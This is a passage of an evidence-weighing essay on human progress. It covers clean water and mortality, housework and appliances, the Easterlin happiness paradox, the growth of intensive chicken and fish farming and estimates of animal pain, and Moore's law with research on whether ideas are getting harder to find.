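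Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees re-examined the question in a study first issued in 2018. They covered 25 cities from 1900 to 1940, corrected some of the earlier data on infant deaths, and included sewage treatment and milk purity rules. Filtration reduced deaths from typhoid, but none of the measures contributed substantially to the fall in total or infant mortality. Their larger sample makes this the better estimate. Death rates were falling quickly in most cities in these decades anyway, so researchers can easily credit a new filtration plant with a decline that was already happening.

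Clean water may still matter more in poor countries. In 2023, Michael Kremer, who built the population model, and several colleagues combined the results of randomised trials in these countries. They estimated, with a wide margin of error, that treating drinking water reduced deaths among children under five by a quarter or more. These children face more contamination than most Americans did by the 1920s.

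### Machines and hours of housework

Piped water also reduced the labour of keeping a family clean. *Never Done*, by the historian Susan Strasser, cites an 1886 estimate that a typical housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying water and moved more than 36 tons of it. Electricity then made laundry much quicker. In the 1940s, the US Rural Electrification Administration timed a farmer's wife as she did a 38-pound load by hand and with electric machines. The machines cut washing from four hours to 41 minutes, and ironing from four and a half hours to an hour and three-quarters.

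The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that inventions like these did not shorten the housewife's day, partly because many of them replaced work that men, children or servants used to do. An iron stove, for example, burned less wood than an open fire, so men and boys had less to chop, but women cooked more elaborate meals on it. Families that bought washing machines stopped sending clothes to a laundry. And as washing became easier, people expected clean shirts and sheets more often. If the farmer's wife had washed and ironed three and a half times as many clothes, she would have saved no time.

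Surveys from the period partly support Cowan. The sociologist Joann Vanek reported in 1974 that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. But over those decades many women took jobs and did less at home, so the women who remained full-time housewives were a smaller and perhaps unusual group.

Karnofsky counts the decline in housework since about 1900 among his signs of improvement. He cites Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, which gives a fall from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 15.5 in 2011. In 2009 the economist Valerie Ramey published a more complete estimate based on the early time diaries. It covers cooking, cleaning, shopping and childcare, and includes women with jobs.

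| Group | Change in weekly hours of housework, 1900–1965 | 1965–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Women of working age | about 6 fewer | about 12 fewer |
| Men of working age | 13 more over the whole period | |

Ramey's figures contradict the strongest version of both arguments. Women's hours of housework fell, but two-thirds of the fall came after 1965, when most American homes already had electricity, running water and a washing machine. Men took over some of the work. Average hours per person across the whole population rose slightly during the century, partly because children, who do little housework, became a smaller share of the population. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood et al., 2005) argues that appliances made it possible for married women to take jobs. This may be true even though the timing matches only loosely, but higher wages for women, smaller families and changing attitudes also gave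 women reasons to spend less time on housework.

Some of the time spent meeting higher standards of cleanliness probably did people good. Joel Mokyr argued in 2000 that housewives cleaned more because scientists had discovered that germs cause disease, and because advertisers and health campaigners told mothers that dirt could kill their children. Any infections this prevented are a benefit that hours of leisure don't measure. But when each family irons its sheets to avoid embarrassment in front of the neighbours, all of them might prefer a lower standard.

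### The Easterlin paradox

American women gained time, income and legal rights after 1970, but Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in 2009 that the happiness women reported in surveys had fallen, both in absolute terms and compared with men's. This is an example of the Easterlin paradox, in which richer people report more satisfaction than poorer people at any given time, but satisfaction doesn't rise with national income over the long run. The economist Richard Easterlin reported in 1974 that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole were no happier in 1970 than in 1946, although their average income had grown a great deal.

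Easterlin's main explanation was that people judge their income by comparing it with other people's. A simple equation shows how this could work:

S = a + b ln(y) − c ln(Y)

S is a person's life satisfaction, y is their own income, Y is the average income in their country, and a, b and c are constants. Suppose b and c are both 0.6. A worker whose income doubles while everyone else's stays the same gains about 0.4 points. If all incomes double, the changes in the last two terms cancel out and nobody's life satisfaction rises.

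Stevenson and Wolfers disputed the paradox in 2008, with data from many more countries than Easterlin had in 1974. They found that satisfaction rose with the logarithm of income at about the same rate within countries as between them, and they found no income beyond which it stopped rising. This is a serious problem for the comparison theory, because if people compared themselves only with their compatriots, people in rich countries would be no more satisfied than people in poor ones. Stevenson and Wolfers also studied Japan, a standard example of growth without rising happiness. The Japanese survey had changed its questions several times, and satisfaction generally rose in the periods when the question stayed the same.

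Even if Stevenson and Wolfers are right, the expected gains are small. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Gallup's worldwide survey, a tenfold difference in national income goes with a difference of about 1.2 points in life satisfaction. A doubling of income would add about 0.36 points. If income grew by 2 per cent a year, satisfaction would rise by only about a hundredth of a point a year, and a small change in the wording of the survey question could hide that.

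Easterlin replied that Stevenson and Wolfers had confused the effects of growth with those of booms and recessions. Satisfaction falls when people lose their jobs and recovers when they find work, so a short series of surveys can show a link between satisfaction and income that disappears over several decades. He and his colleagues pointed to China, where income per person quadrupled between 1990 and 2010 but satisfaction was no higher at the end. Unemployment had risen, and many workers had lost the security of state jobs. The United States still fits the paradox. Its income per person has more than doubled since 1972, when its main social survey began asking about happiness, but reported happiness has shown no lasting rise.

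In recent surveys, people's ratings of their lives have not consistently risen with income. The *World Happiness Report 2025* uses Gallup surveys in which people place themselves on an imaginary ladder with steps from 0 to 10. Between 2010–12 and 2022–24, the American average fell from 7.1 to 6.7 and India's from 4.8 to 4.4, although incomes rose in both countries. Bulgaria's average rose with incomes, from about 4 to about 5.5. Finland's rose from 7.4 to 7.7, the highest in the world, even though its economy had hardly grown per person. Over periods of this length, other influences matter more than growth. Ratings fell most among young Americans, and some researchers blame social media.

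These results support a weaker version of Easterlin's claim. Growth does not guarantee higher satisfaction, even over decades, and a rich country can become less satisfied. But hardly any very poor country has a high average in Gallup's survey, so it would be rash to conclude that national income has no effect.

### Satisfaction in 19 small-scale societies

Gallup's surveys mostly cover people who earn and spend money. Galbraith and colleagues asked 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries how satisfied they were with their lives. The respondents lived largely by farming, fishing, herding or gathering. Few had a regular cash income, so the researchers added up the value of goods such as tools, phones and motorbikes and assumed that a year's income equalled the total. At most sites, this estimate was less than $1,000 a person.

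The average across the sites was 6.8 out of 10, about the same as the American figure on Gallup's ladder. Some of the results appear below.

| Site | Average satisfaction | Value of goods per person |
|---|---|---|
| Western highlands, Guatemala | 8.6 | $560 |
| Juruá River, Brazil | 8.4 | $232 |
| Tsimane' territory, Bolivia | 6.3 | $141 |
| Ordos Desert, China | 5.3 | $4,376 |
| Chiredzi, Zimbabwe | 5.1 | $4 |

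People with more goods still tended to be more satisfied, but differences in wealth explained only about 5 per cent of the variation between individuals. Differences between villages mattered much more. The researchers suggest that trust, family ties and closeness to nature might explain the differences between villages, but they did not test this. They also could not tell whether richer neighbours made people more or less satisfied, so their data neither confirm nor refute Easterlin's explanation.

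The comparison with Gallup is not quite fair, because the questions differ. Galbraith and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were, while Gallup asked them to place their lives on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. The satisfaction question tends to produce higher answers, especially in poor countries. In the most recent round of the World Values Survey, which also asks about satisfaction, the average was one point higher than Gallup's for the same countries, and satisfaction had no clear link with national income. The ladder may lead people to think more about money and status.

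The number scale could also cause problems. At some sites, interviewers had to explain the scale in more detail or let people point to a place on a line. Where they gave examples of good and bad lives, the average score was 5.8, compared with 7.1 elsewhere. The researchers find this reassuring because the difference was not statistically significant. But only four sites used examples, so even a large effect of the wording might not have been statistically significant. People at those four sites may also have been less satisfied with their lives.

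Measures of mood avoid some of these difficulties. Miñarro, Reyes-García and colleagues (2021), in *Happy without money*, interviewed 678 people in fishing communities in the Solomon Islands and Bangladesh about their satisfaction and their emotions on the previous day. They also telephoned 77 fishers at random times to ask how they felt at that moment. All three measures were very high in the communities that used money least. This agreement makes it less likely that the scores were high because people misunderstood a number scale. However, the communities also differed in culture and religion, and five-sixths of the people interviewed were men.

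Another survey had less cheerful results. Reyes-García, Gallois and colleagues (2021), in *Happy just because*, asked 474 Tsimane', Baka and Punan adults in Bolivia, Cameroon and Indonesia to rate their happiness on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The most common answer in each society was "good", and the averages were only a little above the middle of the scale. When people gave reasons, they mentioned health most often. In some cultures, people think it rude or unlucky to say that they are very happy, so a difference of half a point between two societies may not reflect a real difference in happiness. Such customs are unlikely to explain all of the high scores, however, which are also similar to those of the Hadza foragers.

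These surveys are good evidence that people can be satisfied without a high income. They are weaker evidence about the past, because most of these communities have some access to schools, medicines or manufactured tools.

### How real gains can leave scores unchanged

A steady score can mean that nothing has improved, but it can also mean that people have got used to an improvement, as Rousseau thought, and the gain in feeling has faded. Or people may feel better but expect more. A woman in 1950 who rated her life a 7 might have imagined a perfect life as one with an indoor toilet and no debts. Her granddaughter might also answer 7 but imagine one with an interesting career and good health at 85. The granddaughter could then be considerably happier with her life despite giving the same score.

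In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025), Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik examined whether the standards people use to rate their lives had changed. They used old American surveys in which people rated both their current life and their life some years earlier. Suppose the average rating is 6.5 in both 1960 and 1970, but people in 1970 rate their lives in 1960 at only 6. If their memories are accurate, life has improved by half a point by 1970 standards, but the average hasn't changed because standards have risen. After correcting for such changes, Prati and Senik found that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, roughly in line with income, health and education.

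The correction relies on memory, and people who believe in progress may remember the past as worse than it felt. The method would then show an improvement that never happened. Still, the result shows that flat survey scores are weak evidence that life has stayed the same. It also makes the high scores in small-scale societies harder to interpret, since people there may have a different idea of the best life they could hope for.

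Length of life needs no such correction. The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven proposed multiplying life expectancy by average satisfaction, expressed as a fraction, to get "happy life years". World life expectancy was 32 years in 1900 and 73 in 2023. If average satisfaction had been 6 out of 10 at both dates, happy life years would have risen from 19 to 44. The formula is crude, because it treats one year at 8 as equal to two years at 4. But a survey average alone leaves out the decades of life lost when a child dies at the age of two.

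## Intensive animal farming: cheaper meat and the lives of animals

People also began to eat far more meat in the decades when child deaths were falling fastest. The world's meat supply rose from 25 kilograms per person in 1961 to 47 in 2022, and poultry rose from less than 3 kilograms to 17, according to United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) figures in Food Business MEA's *Chicken consumption rises as poultry becomes fastest-growing global meat*. Most of the animals live in intensive systems, where farmers keep large numbers of them in crowded sheds, cages or tanks and bring the feed to them. Karnofsky's conclusion that life has improved covers only humans, and counting these animals could reverse it.

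### How chicken became cheap

Chickens are easy to improve by breeding. According to the University of Alberta, a hen can have about 120 offspring a year and a cock close to 1,000, while a cow may have only one calf. Breeders can therefore choose a few parents from many birds and repeat the selection within months. The modern industry began in 1945 with the "Chicken of Tomorrow", an American contest for meatier birds. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* reports that breeders crossed the winning lines to produce the first commercial hybrids. A chicken took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and now takes five or six.

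Other changes made the new birds more profitable. A few workers could look after tens of thousands of chickens in large sheds. Crowding spreads infection, but antibiotics reduced the losses, and small regular doses also made birds grow faster. Artificial fertiliser helped make the maize and soya in their feed cheap, and feed accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of producing a chicken.

Between 1960 and 2004, American poultry prices rose at half the rate of other prices. The average American ate 9.4 kilograms of chicken in 1950 and 39.2 in 2005. Higher incomes also increased demand, so cheap production explains only part of the rise. Larger sales then gave breeding companies more money for selection and let farmers spread the cost of bigger sheds over more birds, which lowered the price again.

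### Chickens from 1957, 1978 and 2005

Researchers at the University of Alberta measured how breeding had changed chickens by raising three strains in similar pens on the same modern feed. One strain had not been selectively bred since 1957, another since 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005. The researchers raised 180 chicks of each strain for 56 days.

| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Fastest growth per day | Feed per gram of weight gained | Feed per gram of breast meat |
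|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 23 g | 2.9 g | 28.2 g |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 44 g | 2.1 g | 17.0 g |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 104 g | 1.9 g | 9.4 g |

Because the birds had the same feed and housing, the differences must be mostly genetic. The feed suited the 2005 strain best, which may have held the older birds back a little. The measurements show a feed saving of about a third over the 56 days, although the researchers concluded that breeding had halved the feed a chicken needs. Even a third may be too high, since the 1957 birds wasted some of their feed.

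The weights also show roughly how strong the feedback is. Weight at 56 days rose by about 3.4 per cent a year between 1957 and 1978 and about 3.2 per cent between 1978 and 2005. This is close to exponential growth, and the growth rate did not rise even though the market for chicken had grown enormously. The loop seems to have kept improvement going without speeding it up. Improvement is now close to a physical limit. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that a chicken bred to grow as fast as its biology allows would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner than today's birds, which take 34 or 35 days.

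The experiment did not measure pain, but the researchers noticed that the 2005 birds stood with their legs wider apart and their heads drawn back, probably to keep their balance. Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* explains that bone develops more slowly than muscle, so fast growth strains the skeleton and joints, and many birds go lame. According to *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude*, muscles have also outgrown the heart and lungs that supply them with oxygen, which makes birds prone to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen that often kills them. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* notes that fast growth doesn't make heart failure inevitable.

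### Numbers of animals

| Animals killed for food | Number | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals | 87.9 billion | 2024 |
| Farmed fish | 133 billion (range 86–181 billion) | 2022 |
| Farmed crustaceans, such as shrimps | 630 billion (range 310–950 billion) | 2022 |

The figure for land animals comes from Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses FAO data. It was 1.85 per cent higher than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87 per cent. The great majority of these animals were chickens. The other figures come from Fishcount, a group that campaigns for better treatment of fish, and they exclude animals that died before slaughter.

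Governments record farmed fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate how many are killed. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, divided the tonnage of each species by its typical weight at slaughter, which they found mostly through internet searches. They estimated that the number killed rose ninefold between 1990 and 2019, while the tonnage rose about sixfold. The average farmed fish therefore became about a third lighter, so producing a tonne of fish now takes more lives. Most die by suffocation in air or in icy water. Compassion in World Farming's *New study shows huge increase in global farmed fish numbers* (2023) reports that at least 70 per cent have no legal protection.

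The share of animals in intensive systems is less certain. In *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, Anthis and Anthis (2019) estimate that 74 per cent of farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish are kept in them. They warn that the figure for land animals relies heavily on an older source whose method is unclear, and that data on fish farms are scarce. In *How many animals are factory farmed*, Our World in Data considers three-quarters a reasonable estimate for land animals.

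### Estimates of time in pain

Researchers cannot observe an animal's pain directly, so they infer it from injuries and behaviour. In 2000, for example, a University of Bristol team reported that lame chickens chose more feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens did, and that the lamest birds chose the most. This is good evidence that lameness hurts, but it doesn't show how much or for how long.

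The Welfare Footprint Institute has developed a method for estimating both. It sorts pain into four levels: annoying pain, which doesn't disrupt daily activities; hurtful pain, which disrupts them; disabling pain, which prevents most activity and enjoyment; and excruciating pain, which is so bad that many people would rather die than bear it. For each problem, researchers estimate how many animals have it, how long it lasts, and what share of that time they spend at each level. Suppose 30 per cent of chickens go lame for 100 hours each, and the pain is disabling for 40 per cent of that time. The average chicken then spends 0.3 × 100 × 0.4 = 12 hours in disabling pain from lameness. The researchers give a range for each estimate and repeat the calculation thousands of times with different values from those ranges.

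In *The Better Chicken Commitment*, the Welfare Footprint Institute estimated how much pain different reforms would prevent.

| Reform | Disabling pain prevented per bird | Hurtful pain prevented per bird |
|---|---|---|
| Slower-growing meat chickens | 33 hours (13 to 53) | 79 hours (−99 to 260) |
| Slower-growing mothers of meat chickens | 1,800 hours (1,700 to 1,900) | 2,700 hours (2,400 to 3,100) |
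| Aviaries instead of cages for laying hens | 275 hours (180 to 370) | 2,313 hours (1,200 to 3,400) |

The 33 hours would be a reduction of about 66 per cent, so an ordinary meat chicken spends about 50 of the roughly 1,000 hours of its life in disabling pain. The range for hurtful pain includes negative numbers because a slower-growing chicken lives two weeks longer and has more time to suffer. An ordinary meat chicken's mother has the same genes for fast growth and a large appetite, but she would become too heavy to breed well if she ate freely, so farmers keep her hungry for much of her life.

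These figures assume that descriptions of human pain also fit chickens. The data come mostly from northern Europe, where welfare laws are stricter, and few studies have followed birds over time to see when lameness begins. The estimates also leave out many problems that are more common in fast-growing birds, including infections and skin sores, so the benefit of slower growth may be larger than estimated.

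Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework* describes a test in which three poultry scientists who had never used the method repeated four of the Institute's estimates from the same published evidence. For most of the estimates, any two people's ranges overlapped by less than half their combined length. The Institute's estimates of pain were usually lower than the scientists', so there was little sign that the Institute exaggerates. But the ranges were probably too narrow, especially the range of 1,700 to 1,900 hours for a hen's hunger, since the Institute itself calls for more research on how unpleasant that hunger is.

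### Benefits and costs for people

Consumers gained most from cheap chicken, especially those who used to eat very little meat. A child who lives mainly on cereals may lack protein, iron and vitamin B12, and small amounts of meat supply all three. Someone in a rich country who already eats well gets a cheaper dinner and more choice. More efficient chickens also need less land for their feed.

Heavy use of antibiotics on farms also harms people, because it makes bacteria more likely to become resistant and some human infections harder to treat. Compassion in World Farming's *The impact of breed on broiler welfare* (2023) reports that Dutch farms with fast-growing chickens used nine times as much antibiotic in 2022 as farms with slower-growing ones.

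The effect on the climate depends on what the chicken replaces. Faunalytics' *Chicken Welfare Versus Emissions* reports Swedish data in which beef causes at least 17 times as much greenhouse gas as chicken, even when the chickens live in better conditions that raise their emissions. But a beef animal yields more than a hundred times as much meat as a chicken. A person who switches from beef to chicken therefore does less harm to the climate but causes many more animals to live and die on farms.

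### Whether these lives are worse than none

Most farmed animals would never have existed without farming. In 1896 the English writer Leslie Stephen argued that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon. The campaigner Henry Salt replied that an animal that never exists loses nothing. Even if Stephen was right, his argument defends farming only where the animals' lives contain more good than bad, since adding lives that contain more bad makes matters worse.

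Economists have tried to put this on a scale. Fischer (2025), in *Beyond ordinal scales*, describes an index by the economist Romain Espinosa that uses five freedoms, such as freedom from hunger and freedom from fear. Each gets between 0 points, if the animal has that freedom fully, and 4, if its absence is very severe. The index is

welfare = 1 − (total points)/15

A perfect life scores 1, and the worst possible life, with 20 points, scores −1/3. A score below zero means that the animal would be better off dead. Espinosa chose to set zero at 3 points for each freedom. A chicken with 12 points therefore scores 0.2, but it would score −0.2 if he had set zero at 2 points for each freedom. The index therefore can't be used to settle whether a life is worth living, because its designer has to decide in advance where zero lies.

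Estimates of pain can't settle whether these animals' lives are better than no life either, unless someone weighs the pain against pleasure. Sentient Media, a news site about farming, reports that researchers have also added up the time chickens spend enjoying themselves, such as by foraging or basking in the sun. But they would still have to decide how many hours of basking make up for an hour of disabling pain. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), the agricultural economist Bailey Norwood judged that meat chickens have lives slightly better than none and that caged hens have lives much worse than none. Others who know the same facts think meat chickens' lives are also bad overall. The case that a life is worse than none is strongest for caged hens and for the hungry mothers of meat chickens, which suffer for much longer than meat chickens do.

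### The weight of a chicken's pain

Philosophers also disagree about how much an animal's pain matters compared with a person's. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that equal pain matters equally, whatever the species. On this view, a person's life can still be worth more than a chicken's, since a person has plans and relationships that a chicken doesn't. Others think that human pain matters more in itself, or that a chicken's simpler brain produces weaker feelings.

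Giving a chicken's pain a low weight doesn't remove the problem, because people kill so many chickens. According to Faunalytics' *The Unintended Consequences Of Slow-Growing Chickens*, the total is about 70 billion a year, or roughly nine for each person alive. If each chicken spends 50 hours in disabling pain, that is 450 hours per person per year. If a chicken's pain matters a hundredth as much as a person's, this is equivalent to four and a half hours of disabling human pain per person per year. If it matters a thousandth as much, the equivalent is 27 minutes. Many people would refuse four and a half hours of such pain in exchange for cheap chicken, but might accept 27 minutes. The calculation leaves out milder pain and all other animals. It also treats every chicken as a fast-growing bird in ordinary conditions, which makes the total somewhat too high.

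Surveys of what people would pay to help animals are a poor way to choose the weight. Fischer cites a study in which people offered about the same amount to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 waterbirds. He prefers to set a value for helping one animal and multiply it by the number affected. He accepts that a single number may not distinguish brief agony from long, mild stress. But many governments already compare the costs and benefits of new rules in money, and usually leave animals out.

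### Reforms and the number of birds

Moving hens out of cages prevents a great deal of pain if the Welfare Footprint Institute's estimates are even roughly right. It is less clear whether it makes their lives worth living. Norwood thought it did, but barely. Hens in aviaries can walk, perch and lay in nests, though some researchers worry that these hens break bones more often. The Institute is preparing a fuller comparison in *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*.

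Reform may also change the number of meat chickens. Faunalytics describes an economic model of American farms in which switching to slower-growing breeds reduced disabling pain by 75 per cent. But supplying the same amount of meat took 48 per cent more birds, and the total time chickens spent on farms rose by 69 per cent. Even if the 75 per cent reduction is per bird, total disabling pain would still fall by 63 per cent. The reform therefore suits anyone who mainly wants to reduce severe pain. Whether the larger number of birds is a further benefit or a harm depends on whether their lives are worth living. The model assumes that people would buy just as much chicken at a higher price, so it probably overstates the increase in birds.

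Slower-growing chickens need about 27 per cent more feed energy to reach the same weight, according to *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits*. A farmer who switches to them when others don't may lose customers to cheaper competitors. The Royal Veterinary College's *New research from the RVC reveals differing views* cites cost, environmental effects and a gap between what consumers understand and what they buy as reasons why few British producers have switched. But change is possible, since more than half of Dutch meat chickens are now slower-growing breeds.

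### No say in the matter

Farmed animals have no say in how they are treated, unlike the handloom weavers, who could petition Parliament, and their grandchildren, who could join unions and vote. Some researchers fear that people could also lose their say to AI systems. Breeders choose a chicken's genes, farmers choose its surroundings, and shoppers and lawmakers decide how much its welfare is worth to them. Researchers can learn something about what animals want by measuring how hard they will work to get it, for example by pushing a weighted door. But the Welfare Footprint Institute reports that after some eighty years of commercial breeding, researchers still know little about how strongly meat chickens want to forage, perch or bathe in dust.

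## Computer chips: faster machines from a growing research effort

Chicken breeders made their birds about 3 per cent heavier each year for half a century. Over much of the same period, chip makers doubled the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip about every two years. Engineers also use computers to design new chips and run the factories that make them, so chips contribute directly to their own improvement. Yet the doublings did not come faster as computers got better, and companies needed more and more researchers to maintain the pace.

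### How chips help to make chips

Intel's engineers drew much of the 4004 by hand. That processor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. A modern chip can have tens of billions, too many to draw by hand. Designers now write a description of what the chip should do, and software turns it into a circuit, arranges the parts and simulates the result. A mistake found in simulation may take a day to fix, while the same mistake in a finished chip can take months. Faster computers can run more of these simulations.

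Computers also help with manufacturing. Factories print circuits by shining light through a patterned plate onto silicon. The light blurs the finest details, so engineers use computers to calculate a distorted pattern that blurs into the intended one. Other computers control the machines and look for defects.

Chip sales also sustain the loop by providing much of the money for new factories. A factory for the most advanced chips costs well over $10 billion, and the company must pay for it before selling anything made there. Better chips have also created new markets, from pocket calculators to phones and data centres, which help fund the next factory. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, treats this as a general pattern, in which efficiency makes new ideas easier to develop and test and frees more time and energy for research.

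Rising costs work against the loop. More than twenty companies made the most advanced processors around 2000, but only three could still do so twenty years later.

### Moore's law and Kurzweil's extension

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for another ten years, and in 1975 he changed the expected doubling time to two years. Moore's law describes what companies achieved, not a law of physics, and the industry came to use it as a target. Doubling every two years means growing by 41 per cent a year, or about 35 per cent as a continuously compounded rate, which is the figure economists use. At that pace, the number of transistors on a chip would multiply by about three million between 1971 and 2014.

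This growth is extraordinarily fast, but it is exponential rather than hyperbolic. Ray Kurzweil made a stronger claim in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and a 2001 essay. According to his law of accelerating returns, the pace of technical change itself rises exponentially, so the twenty-first century would contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He argued that when one technology nears its limits, people invent another to replace it.

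His best evidence is the cost of computing since 1900. Mechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and then chips, and the number of calculations a dollar could buy kept rising. By his estimate, the doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to one year by 2001. In 2007, the economist William Nordhaus studied the same history and also found enormous gains, but with a sharp break around the Second World War rather than smooth acceleration.

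Kurzweil also plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer and found that the gaps between them kept shrinking. Critics such as the biologist PZ Myers accused him of choosing milestones to fit the pattern. For example, if a list has one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000 and one from 1,000, each gap is a tenth as long as the one before only because of how the events were chosen. Kurzweil replied that fifteen lists drawn from other sources showed the same pattern. This makes deliberate selection less likely, but the lists could still share a bias because everyone who compiles one knows far more about recent events than about ancient ones.

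He also offered a simple model. In slightly simplified form, it is

V = aW and dW/dt = bNV

V is the computing power a dollar buys, W is knowledge of how to build computers, N is spending on computing, and a and b are constants. Knowledge therefore grows at the rate abN. If spending is constant, growth is exponential, and if spending rises exponentially, so does the growth rate. Growth accelerates only because spending rises, and the model assumes that a dollar never becomes less effective at producing growth.

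Kurzweil's forecasts were least reliable where he extended the pattern beyond computing. In 1999 he predicted that life expectancy would exceed 100 years by 2019, but that year it was about 73 worldwide.

### The growing cost of each doubling

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested whether a given research effort keeps producing the same percentage growth. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the average income of male graduates. If a company spends $30 million when such graduates earn $100,000, it counts as having 300 "effective researchers", even though some of the money goes on equipment. Less able researchers usually earn less, so they add less to the total.

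The economists combined the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about the same rate. In the published version, Bloom and colleagues (2020) concluded that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If each researcher had remained as productive as in 1971, density would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

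The same method gave similar results elsewhere.

| Field | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Maize yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

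The crop figures count only research on better seeds. When Bloom and colleagues added research on pests and weeds, research productivity fell much less for maize and rose for cotton. For heart disease, they measured research effort by the number of published clinical trials. In cancer research, each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Cancer research had been getting more productive before the mid-1980s, however, so a field's research productivity can rise before it falls.

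The figure for the whole economy matters because new fields might make up for the exhaustion of old ones. Here the economists measured improvement by total factor productivity, the growth in output that more labour and capital can't explain. They estimated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep productivity growing at the same rate. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up study by Boeing and Hünermund (2020) found the same problem outside the United States.

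### Jones's equation

Jones had raised this problem in the 1990s. In Paul Romer's influential model of 1990, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so twice as many researchers would permanently double it. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrial economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified model. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives a version that can be written as

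dA/dt = c R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, R is the number of researchers, c is a constant, and 1 − β replaces the φ in Jones's version of Kremer's model. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, for example, invented the integrated circuit separately within months of each other, when one of them would have been enough. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas if λ is 1, but raises it by only 68 per cent if λ is 0.75.

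The exponent β measures how quickly percentage improvements get harder. Dividing both sides by A makes this clearer:

growth rate of A = c R^λ / A^β

As A rises, the same number of researchers produces a lower growth rate. Each doubling of A lowers that rate by 13 per cent if β is 0.2 and by 87.5 per cent if β is 3.

If R is fixed, this is the basic growth equation with r equal to 1 − β. If the growth rate starts at g, it is g/(1 + βgt) after t years. The table applies this formula to chips and the US economy, using rounded estimates of β from Bloom and colleagues, who assumed that λ is 1.

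| Years with the same number of researchers | Chip density (β = 0.2) | US productivity (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% a year | 1.5% a year |
| 10 | 21% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 15% | 0.8% |
| 40 | 9% | 0.5% |

Without a growing research effort, chips would keep improving, but more and more slowly. If the industry's research force had stayed at its 1971 size until 2014, chips would have become about a thousand times as dense over that period, instead of three million times.

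For growth to stay constant, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β. This requires

growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of R) / β

With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, 35 per cent annual growth in chip density requires 7 per cent annual growth in research effort, which doubles the research force every ten years. This is close to what happened. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because research effort grew quickly, not because chips were an unusually hard field. Chips had the lowest β that Bloom and colleagues estimated, and demand for better chips was strong enough to pay for the extra research. Since companies treated Moore's law as a target, they probably spent roughly what it took to stay on schedule.

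Existing knowledge therefore did help produce further knowledge, with r at about 0.8, but this effect was too weak to sustain even exponential growth on its own. Growth remained exponential because the research force kept expanding.

A whole economy can't expand its research force faster than its population forever. Jones estimates that population growth accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2 per cent annual growth in American income per person since 1950. Most of the rest came from longer schooling, a larger share of people working, especially women, and a larger share of workers doing research. None of these can keep rising indefinitely, so growth in ideas should eventually slow to a rate set by population growth. Jones thinks bringing more talented people in China and India into research, along with women whom discrimination has kept out, could postpone the slowdown. He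 also thinks AI might replace some researchers.

### Disputes over what counts as an idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on what counts as an idea. If an idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, research productivity fell 18-fold. But if it adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose 64,000-fold, because chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly finds it unsurprising that doubling a chip's density takes more people when the chip is already tens of millions of times as dense.

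Both calculations are compatible with Jones's equation. With β at 0.2, better chips make it easier to add another million transistors but harder to add another 10 per cent. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the relevant question for a claim of runaway growth, because a loop that can't sustain a constant percentage rate by itself can't sustain a rising one. The objection is stronger against their comparisons between fields, because they measured crops by percentage growth but medicine by years of life saved.

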